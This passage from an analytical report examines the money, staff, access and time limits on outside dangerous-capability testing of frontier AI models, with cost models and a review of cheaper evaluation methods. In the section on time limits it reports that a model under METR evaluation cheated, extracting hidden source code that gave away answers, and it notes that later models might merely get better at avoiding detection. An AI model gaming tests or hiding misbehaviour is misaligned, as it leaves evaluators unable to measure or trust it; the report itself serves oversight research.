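| 2026, to December 5 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 3 | at least 5 |

The 2026 figures are approximate. Anthropic's count of eleven runs from Claude Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2 and excludes Sonnet 5.5, which may have been released alongside another model. Google's count of five consists of Gemini 3.1 Pro and four models released in the autumn. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that those four came out within seven weeks. Some of them may be small enough to exclude. Even so, the three companies together released a large model about every 16 days.

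The METR figures come mostly from a dated list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, with the Mythos 5.1 evaluation added. The list has no Gemini model, although Google took part in the Frontier Risk Report. The last column adds tests that AISI, Apollo Research or other outsiders ran in 2025 on two Claude releases, and AISI's 2026 cyber tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

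The falling share overstates the problem, because not every release needs a new assessment. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, released six weeks earlier. External evaluators also publish results sooner than they used to. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a May 2024 blog post, reported that METR seemed to have had no special access to new models since the first half of 2023. METR published its evaluation of GPT-4o 12 weeks after release and that of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19 weeks after release. In 2025, it published its evaluations of GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 on the day each model was released.

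### Days instead of weeks

Early results are less useful if the evaluators had to rush. There are few published figures for how long evaluators had to test a model, and most are below the European Union's standard.

| Model or rule | Who tested | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Outside evaluators | 1 week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
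| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators | At least 20 business days for most models |

The 2025 figures and the EU standard come from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests, build scaffolds for the model or repeat failed runs. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that their time had shrunk from weeks to days. Axios didn't name the testers or say how many there were, so this is evidence only that some testing periods have shrunk.

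Longer windows also make developers' employees support the evaluators for longer, and they may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a developer may change the model during those 20 business days, so the evaluators might test something quite different from what customers get.

Evaluators can't always use the whole window. Testers told Axios that they often share one connection to the model with other testers, and that it has a usage cap. The effect of a cap is easy to calculate:

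**days needed = total tokens / (tokens allowed per minute × 1,440)**

Suppose a developer caps usage at 2 million tokens a minute and four evaluators share that equally. The worked example of 1,020 attempts, which uses about 1.9 billion tokens, would take one evaluator 2.7 days. But 355 attempts that each used a full 50 million tokens would take almost 25 days, longer than any of the actual windows in the table. An evaluator with the full 2 million tokens a minute would need about six days. The cap is invented, but it shows why free credits don't help an evaluator who can't use them fast enough.

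Evaluators can also get access late. In a critical blog post, *METR DFIR Role*, Ottenheimer (2026) says the investigators at OpenAI spent their first two visits on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and got the full set only on the third.

A short window also leaves the developer little time to act on the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Companies may have fixed some problems without saying so, and many of the reports came out after release, so short testing windows can't be the whole explanation. But if developers often don't respond publicly even to significant findings, more assessments won't necessarily make models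 safer.

### A simple capacity model

An evaluator needs money, staff and access for every assessment, and whichever runs out first sets the limit:

**assessments per year = the smallest of (annual budget / cost per assessment), (staff-weeks available / staff-weeks per assessment) and (testing windows offered)**

METR's $71 million in commitments would pay for about seven investigations that each used $10 million of computing, if METR spent none of it on salaries. Spread over three years, the money comes to about $24 million a year.

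METR had 35 staff in August, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays a Business Insider article. If half of them work on assessments for 46 weeks a year, METR has 805 staff-weeks a year for assessments. The table combines these figures with the earlier cost estimates to show how many assessments METR could do in a year if it did only one kind, assuming that a two-month investigation takes ten people.

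| Kind of work | Staff-weeks each | Limit set by money | Limit set by money, with donated credits | Limit set by staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light pre-release check | 4 to 15 | 180 to 440 | 210 to 550 | 54 to 200 |
| Full assessment, one domain | 32 to 64 | 36 to 76 | 43 to 91 | 13 to 25 |
| Two-month investigation | 87 | 2 | 58 | 9 |

Donated credits make little difference to how many ordinary assessments METR could run, because it would run out of staff before money either way. They matter much more for long investigations. METR could afford two a year if it paid for its own computing. With free computing, it could afford 58 but would have enough staff for only nine.

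The staff limits are optimistic because they treat METR's employees as interchangeable, when a good policy researcher can't necessarily run a cyber test. METR also spends much of its time on research and larger projects. If 8 to 20 people worked on the Frontier Risk Report for 13 weeks, as assumed earlier, that project used 104 to 260 of the 805 staff-weeks.

By the same arithmetic, testing all 21 of the 2026 releases in three domains, without laboratory trials, would cost about $20 million to $42 million. The lower figure is less than one year's share of METR's new commitments. But the work would take 44 to 88 specialists a year, and METR's entire staff is 35. There are other evaluators, including AISI and Apollo Research, but they have other work too.

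### Money, people, access or time?

METR is known to have done three pre-release evaluations in 2026, though its staff could have done many more light checks, which suggests that access is the tightest limit. But developers and governments also seem to be asking for more than METR can deliver. In May 2026 its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced compared to the scale and pace of AI development" (quoted in Haggstrom, 2026, *The situation we are in*). She said METR was struggling, among other things, to build benchmarks fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims, and run all the assessments that companies and governments request.

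If METR can't meet every request, the number of published evaluations is a poor measure of how many opportunities developers offer to test their models. A staff shortage would then explain why METR does so few assessments, and limited access and time would explain why some of them are shallow.

Barnes has since told Business Insider, as 金融界 reports, that METR can raise the money it needs but that a shortage of skilled people limits its growth. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 and still struggling to hire. Barnes has an interest in attracting applicants, but the salaries are some evidence for her claim, because a nonprofit wouldn't normally offer half a million dollars for a job that was easy to fill.

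Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, emphasizes access more. He told Axios that short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all seem to arise because developers can decide whether outsiders test their models at all. Evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies. Barnes and Chan could both be right, since an evaluator with twice the staff would run more tests but have no more power to insist on a longer window.

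Money may still be the main constraint for evaluators without METR's donors or free credits. A small group would probably never have started the OpenAI investigation if it had to pay list price for the $400,000 of computing involved.

### Is funding growing fast enough?

Funding has grown quickly. METR (2025) said in its November progress report that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. By August it had secured commitments for almost five times that total, although they may cover several years. Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend far more.

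With more money, evaluators can hire more people, at least gradually. Another 35 employees at $503,000 each would cost METR $17.6 million a year. The existing staff would cost $8.7 million at the $119 an hour used earlier, bringing the total to about $26 million a year. At that rate, $71 million would last about two years and eight months if METR spent it on nothing else. Some specialists cost even more. Ottenheimer reports that METR advertised a cyberforensics job at $402,048 to $578,583, or $193 to $278 an hour, about twice the rate used for most of the staff estimates here.

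When one evaluator hires from another, the total number of testers stays the same. It grows only if people move from other work, such as jobs at AI companies, or if someone trains new testers. At the current rate, the three companies would release about ten more large models during a six-month training period.

Extra staff can shorten only some of the work, because some steps have to wait for others. Evaluators can't read transcripts before the model has produced them, and they may not know a test is broken until they have seen how a model behaves on it. A full assessment in one domain takes 4 to 8 people eight weeks, and 16 to 32 people could finish it in two only if all the work could be done in parallel.

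In June 2026, for example, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without safety restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating.

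| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, relying on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. METR had good access to the model, but its own main test contributed little to this conclusion.

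Buying more tokens during the window wouldn't have fixed this, because more runs of an exploitable task produce more cheating. Tasks that are harder to cheat on might have fixed it, but an evaluator has to pay for them months ahead. That early spending leaves less to do once the window opens, which is the best argument that money can partly make up for a lack of time.

Evaluators can't finish all their preparation before they have the model. They can prepare for the kinds of cheating they have already seen, but a more capable model may cheat in new ways, and they would then need time to repair the tasks and run them again. Only the developer can give them that time, either by choice or because a law requires it. If each week of delay costs $1 million in lost sales, as assumed earlier, extending the testing window from one week to the EU's four could cost a developer about $3 million, which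 is a strong reason to keep windows short.

The EU code may counter that pressure, but the testing windows it recommends would overlap at the current pace of releases. Google's four autumn releases came about 16 days apart on average. If evaluators had four weeks with each model before its release, they would often be testing two Google models at once, while Anthropic and OpenAI also had models in testing.

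Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting the effort by matching evaluators' access to how much the model has changed. For a minor update, evaluators might need only to query the model and have some basic information about it. A big jump in ability might justify letting them train the model further and see some of its internal workings, and a step change might justify full access. But someone has to decide which kind of release it is before detailed testing starts, and at first only the developer has the evidence.

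### Testing throughout the year

Some evaluators argue that the release date is the wrong deadline for testing. Apollo Research bases its case for embedded evaluators on this argument, and the attack on Hugging Face supports it because the attack happened during an internal test.

METR similarly argues in its June 2026 progress report that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than testing a single model at its public release, at least for risks from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation gives part of the reason. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved fairly openly. If a later model seemed to misbehave less, it might be safer or just better at avoiding detection, and METR says evaluators can't tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems.

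Assessing a whole company doesn't automatically produce faster results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this on November 5, 16 weeks later, and Anthropic had released at least three more large models by then. That is slow for an early warning, though METR might reach such a conclusion sooner if its team were already inside the company.

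The cost of continuous work depends mainly on how many companies the evaluators cover. The table shows the estimated annual cost for one company, assuming six embedded staff, a monthly run of the 1,020-attempt suite, and a quarterly analysis on the scale of the six-day OpenAI investigation.

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Six embedded evaluators at $119 an hour | $1.5 million |
| Twelve runs of the test suite | $120,000 to $260,000 |
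| Four large transcript analyses | $1.6 million |
| New tests and human baselines | $270,000 to $640,000 |
| Security | $600,000 to $1 million |
| **Total** | **$4.1 million to $5.0 million** |

Covering Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would cost about $10.5 million to $11.7 million a year if the evaluators shared tests and security. Paying all 18 embedded staff $503,000 each would raise that to roughly $15 million to $16 million. METR's commitments could pay for this for more than four years if METR spent them on nothing else. Donated credits would cut the cost by about $5 million a year.

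That is less than the $20 million to $42 million for testing all 21 releases in three domains, and the labour cost wouldn't rise if the companies released twice as many models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the embedded team would look mostly for misbehaviour and signs of automated research and do much less biology or cyber testing. It would also still require 18 people, equal to half of METR's staff.

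A less intensive option is to repeat the Frontier Risk Report every quarter. At the earlier estimate of $0.7 million to $1.8 million per report, four reports a year would cost $2.8 million to $7.2 million and cover four companies. But each report takes 13 weeks, so the same 8 to 20 people would have to start the next one as soon as they finished the last.

Release still matters for misuse, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is much more dangerous once millions of people can use it. Evaluators therefore have good reason to test the final version with the safeguards customers will encounter. The release date also gives evaluators some leverage, since a developer that wants reassuring results by a certain day has a reason to cooperate. An embedded team could make these final tests faster by learning about the model during training.

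Continuous testing also needs even more cooperation from developers than a short window does. METR lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that it carried out without the developers' involvement. Evaluators can take as long as they like with models like these, whose weights anyone can download, but they can start only after the release.

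## What would make assessments cheaper, and what would be lost?

Most published cost-saving methods reduce computing costs, which are only about 15% of the cost of a full outside assessment in one domain. Halving them would save roughly $25,000 to $50,000 of a total of $315,000 to $663,000. Reducing the time people spend could save more, but there is less evidence on how that affects accuracy.

### Testing on fewer tasks

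Large question sets contain a lot of repetition. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied HELM, a collection of question sets with 65,000 examples at its core. They cut the computing it needs by a factor of up to 200 with only minor changes to the ranking of models. Their method tests each new model on a small sample of questions, then uses more questions only for models that look like the best. Hugging Face describes another project that shrank a set of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

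Hugging Face reports that agentic suites shrink by only 2 to 3.5 times. That figure comes from Ndzomga's method, which keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The information a result gives about an agent's ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability of solving the task, so it is highest when *p* is 50%. On seven suites, this filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the remaining tasks ranked agents much as the full suites did. The filter saved about $447 per agent across the six suites with known costs.

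Agentic suites have fewer tasks to cut. Those in Ndzomga's study have 45 to 307, so a hundredfold reduction would leave at most three. The tasks also have limited overlap, since the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks was between 0.03 and 0.30. Performance also depends on the scaffold, so tasks that represent the suite well for one scaffold may not for another. For tests in which the agent has to train a model, Hugging Face found no general way to shrink the suite.

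A shortened test can rank models perfectly and still be wrong about whether one has crossed a danger threshold. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards above a score of 50%, and a model's true score is 55%. A shortened test might correctly rank the model above every earlier one but score it at 44%, in which case it wouldn't get the safeguards it needs.

Errors of that size are realistic. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) cut question sets to a tenth of their size and predicted full scores using the results of 30 other models. When the new models resembled those 30, the best method was off by 1.5 points on average. When the 30 came from the weaker half and the new models from the top 30%, it was off by 10.5 points. Averaging a random sample of questions was off by 3.1 points. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026)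 also found that the newest models on one leaderboard were harder to predict than randomly chosen ones, whichever selection method it used. Since a frontier model is usually stronger than the models used to fit a shortened test, evaluators who have to cut a test may do better to pick tasks at random.

Ndzomga's filter has another drawback for testing dangerous capabilities because it drops the tasks that almost every agent fails. Those tasks add mostly noise to a ranking, but a first success on one of them may be what the evaluator is looking for. Ndzomga advises against using the filter for claims about absolute ability and recommends a full run after a large jump in capability.

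A shortened suite works better for checking whether a new model is weaker than one a developer has already judged safe. Even with an unfamiliar scaffold, the best selection methods rank about 90% of agent pairs correctly.

### Stopping a run early

*EarlyEval*, by Shi and colleagues, keeps every task but shortens the attempts. In one of their examples, an agent fixed a bug at step 23, then tested the fix for another 22 steps. An observer who knew the answer could have recorded a success at step 23.

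EarlyEval works in three steps:

1. It collects complete runs by earlier agents on the same test, along with their outcomes, and divides each run into partial runs.
2. It trains two predictors made of decision trees. One estimates the probability that a partial run will succeed, and the other the probability that it will fail. They use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and the wording of commands, plus overlap with a reference solution if there is one.
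3. After each step of a new run, it stops and records a success if the first probability reaches a threshold, or a failure if the second does. Otherwise the agent continues.

Shi and colleagues always tested the predictors on agents left out of the training data. For TerminalBench, they also left out every agent that used the same model as the tested agent or, in a second test, the same scaffold.

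| Test and threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Output tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 0.95 | 26% | 33% | 29% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new model, 0.90 | 25% | 43% | 28% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new scaffold, 0.85 | 18% | 29% | 17% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon, 0.90 | 23% | 44% | 29% | 0.9 points |

Lower thresholds save more steps but cause larger errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a threshold of 0.75 saved 63% of steps, with an average error of 4.1 points.

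Most of the steps saved on TerminalBench, and all of those saved on Toolathlon, came from stopping runs that seemed to be failing. When a new model was tested on TerminalBench, about one in ten of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Stopping apparent failures lowered agents' scores by 2 points on average, but one agent using Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 points. Strong agents have more successes to lose, and they may recover more often from a bad start. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this error makes the most capable models look safer than they are. A predictor trained on older agents may stop a run that a newer agent would have completed successfully with more tokens.

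Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for comparing agents during development, and full runs for final scores. EarlyEval also needs earlier runs of the same test, so it can't help with a new one. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities could stop only the runs that look likely to succeed, and let a few of those finish as a check. On SWE-bench Verified, that would save about 11% of steps.

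### Repeating tasks fewer times

AISI's tool optstop reduces the number of repeat attempts. After each result, it updates the range that probably contains the model's true score, and it stops testing once that range is narrow enough. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested it in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten planned attempts at each item. With a target range of 5 percentage points, optstop cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% and changed scores by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale.

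Those savings depend on the evaluator having planned ten attempts per item, and AISI acknowledges that one who had planned fewer might save less. The trials used question sets and writing tasks, with models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so they provide little evidence about long agentic tasks.

In three of the nine settings, optstop stopped after 54 to 142 attempts, too few to try all 200 items even once. That may be enough to estimate an average, but the result of a danger test can depend on one of the items left out. To guard against missing rare successes, the tool requires a range five times narrower before testing stops if the estimated success rate is below 1%. But a model that reliably solves one challenge in a suite of 71 scores 1.4%, so the safeguard wouldn't apply at its default setting.

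Pilditch argues that evaluators should put the savings from optstop toward testing rare events and tasks at the edge of a model's ability. This wouldn't reduce the total cost, but it could make the results more informative.

### Finding the smallest useful budget

Evaluators could also save money if they knew how many tokens a model needs before its score stops rising. In July 2026, AISI said it was working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computing still lets a model solve harder tasks.

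*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines a similar idea precisely, as the smallest budget at which a model reaches at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy and stays there at every larger budget. On two sets of routine mathematics problems, the smallest budget tested, 256 tokens of reasoning, was enough. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, no budget met the definition because accuracy never stabilised. Many cyber tests would probably have the same problem, since models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

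An evaluator first has to pay for runs well above the minimum to find it. The method saves money only if the same minimum holds for later models, but newer models tend to make use of larger budgets than older ones.

AISI is also developing ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs. A simple forecast would assume that each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points. In AISI's earlier example, a model scored 5% at 2 million tokens and gained about 5.4 points per doubling, so it would score about 16% at 8 million and 30% at 50 million. Stopping at 8 million tokens instead of 50 million would cut the maximum cost of an attempt from $108 to $17 at the Claude Fable 5.2 rate used earlier. If the measured gain per doubling were wrong by one point, the forecast for 50 million tokens would be off by about 2.6 points.

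A forecast like this estimates how many more tasks a model would solve, but not which ones. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so runs capped at 8 million would include no complete successes on which to base a forecast.

### Screening models first

Instead of making every test cheaper, an evaluator can give every model a cheap screen and reserve the expensive tests for those that look dangerous:

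**total cost = models × cost of screen + flagged models × cost of full assessment**

Suppose that 4 of 20 new models are dangerous, a screen costs $100,000 and a full assessment costs $500,000. Fully assessing all 20 would cost $10 million. The figures in the table are for a screen that wrongly flags a quarter of the safe models and a full assessment that is always correct.

| False-negative rate of the screen | Models flagged, on average | Total cost | Saving | Dangerous models missed, on average |
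|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 | $5.8 million | $4.2 million | 0.4 |
| 30% | 6.8 | $5.4 million | $4.6 million | 1.2 |
| 50% | 6.0 | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | 2.0 |

A screen that misses more dangerous models saves more money, because fewer models go on to a full assessment, so an evaluator can't judge a screen by its savings. Even the best screen in the table saves only $10.5 million for each dangerous model it misses. If a missed model would cause more damage than that on average, full testing would be the better choice.

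But evaluators may not have the staff for full testing. At the 32 to 64 staff-weeks estimated earlier, 20 full assessments would take 640 to 1,280 staff-weeks. The best screen would cut that to about 320 to 790 staff-weeks, which half of METR's staff could just manage in a year. Without screening, some models might get no outside test.

A screen's false-negative rate also depends on how far a model has passed the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, present a theoretical model in which an evaluator estimates danger from the most severe ability that any test detects. If the tests are equally sensitive throughout the range above the threshold, then:

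**chance of missing the crossing = e^(−*k* × *d*)**

Here *k* is the sensitivity of the tests and *d* is how far the model is past the threshold. If a screen misses 10% of models at a given distance past the threshold, it misses 32% at half that distance and 56% at a quarter of it. A screen is therefore least reliable for models that have only just become dangerous, which are the ones an early warning should catch. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to measure.

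Developers already test in stages, often by comparing a new model with earlier ones, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra suggests another approach, in which a developer adds safeguards whenever a screening test is inconclusive. This can avoid the cost of a full assessment, but the developer has to pay for the safeguards and may restrict a harmless model.

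Comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor can miss gradual change. If a 10-point rise triggers a full assessment, five updates that each add 4 points would raise the score by 20 points without triggering one. Comparing each update with the last fully assessed model would avoid this at almost no extra cost.

### Using models in place of people

*PaperBench* shows how much automated grading can save. Each paper has about 416 grading criteria. An expert who spent one minute on each would cost about $825 per paper at $119 an hour, while a small model grades a paper for $66. Hugging Face describes a version that doesn't run the submitted code, which cuts grading to $10 per paper and halves the cost of the attempts. But that version can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

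Automated scoring can go badly wrong, even when no language model does the scoring. Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks on one customer service test. Ndzomga cites a review of ten widely used agent benchmarks, which found that seven let agents pass without the relevant ability or gave credit for incorrect work.

These errors make models look more capable than they are, so people can catch them by checking the attempts the grader passed. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of 1,020 attempts, and an automated grader misjudges 5% of successes and 5% of failures. The grader would pass about 60 attempts, of which only about 10 would be real successes. Having a person check those 60 at 20 minutes each would cost about $2,400, compared with about $40,000 for all 1,020. Checking only the passed attempts would miss half a success on average. That would hardly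 affect an average score, but if the model had succeeded only once, there would be a 5% chance of missing that success.

The 5% is an assumption, and real errors may not be random. A grader might repeatedly fail to recognise an unusual solution, and more attempts wouldn't fix that. Shi and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the outcomes of unfinished coding runs. It was right on 91% of the runs it stopped, compared with 95% for their decision trees. Grading a finished run should be easier than predicting its outcome, but these results give little reason to assume a language model will beat a simpler program.

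Models are less convincing as substitutes for human baselines. In *AlphaEval*, the AI's time estimates were far too high in one field and too low in another. *TasteVal* uses an older model for comparison, but still relies on results from human experts.

Using models to draft tasks may save more. At 30 hours per task and $119 an hour, 100 tasks cost $357,000. If a model drafted them and an expert spent five hours checking each one, the labour would cost about $60,000. Five hours is a guess, and an expert might need much longer to confirm that a difficult task was solvable and had no shortcut. Models may also be worst at writing the tasks evaluators need most, which are those just beyond what models can do.

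### Sharing logs and results

Several organisations often pay to run the same model on the same test. Hugging Face gives the example of a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying for overlapping runs. If all four ran the evaluation in the earlier worked example, sharing one set of results would save $30,000 to $66,000.

The Every Eval Ever project provides a standard format for such records, along with tools that convert logs from common testing software. By Hugging Face's own figures, compression can already cut an agentic suite by a factor of 2 to 3.5, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that using each expensive run twice would save more than every compression technique combined. But sharing logs preserves the full results, while compressing a suite preserves little more than the ranking.

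Shared records also allow other savings. Shi and colleagues trained EarlyEval on more than 21,000 runs from public sources. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) predicts a model's scores from responses by earlier models, even if those models answered different questions.

Publishing full logs of dangerous-capability tests could cost more than it saves. Logs can contain the tasks and their solutions, and developers may then include these in training data. Under the earlier assumptions, building and baselining a suite costs $34,000 to $80,000 for each of the eight models it tests. If a leak ruined the suite after four models, the evaluator would lose $136,000 to $320,000, several times what sharing had saved. A log of a successful cyberattack or a workable biological protocol could also help someone repeat it.

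Evaluators could publish less than their full logs. Ndzomga asks for a table with one row for each agent and task, giving the outcome, model, scaffold and date. If the task names were coded, the table would let others study which tasks are redundant without revealing any solutions. It wouldn't let them check for cheating, train a tool like EarlyEval or notice that a badly connected scaffold had made the model look weak. For those purposes, evaluators would have to share full logs privately with organisations they trust to keep the logs secure, each of which would need its own security measures.
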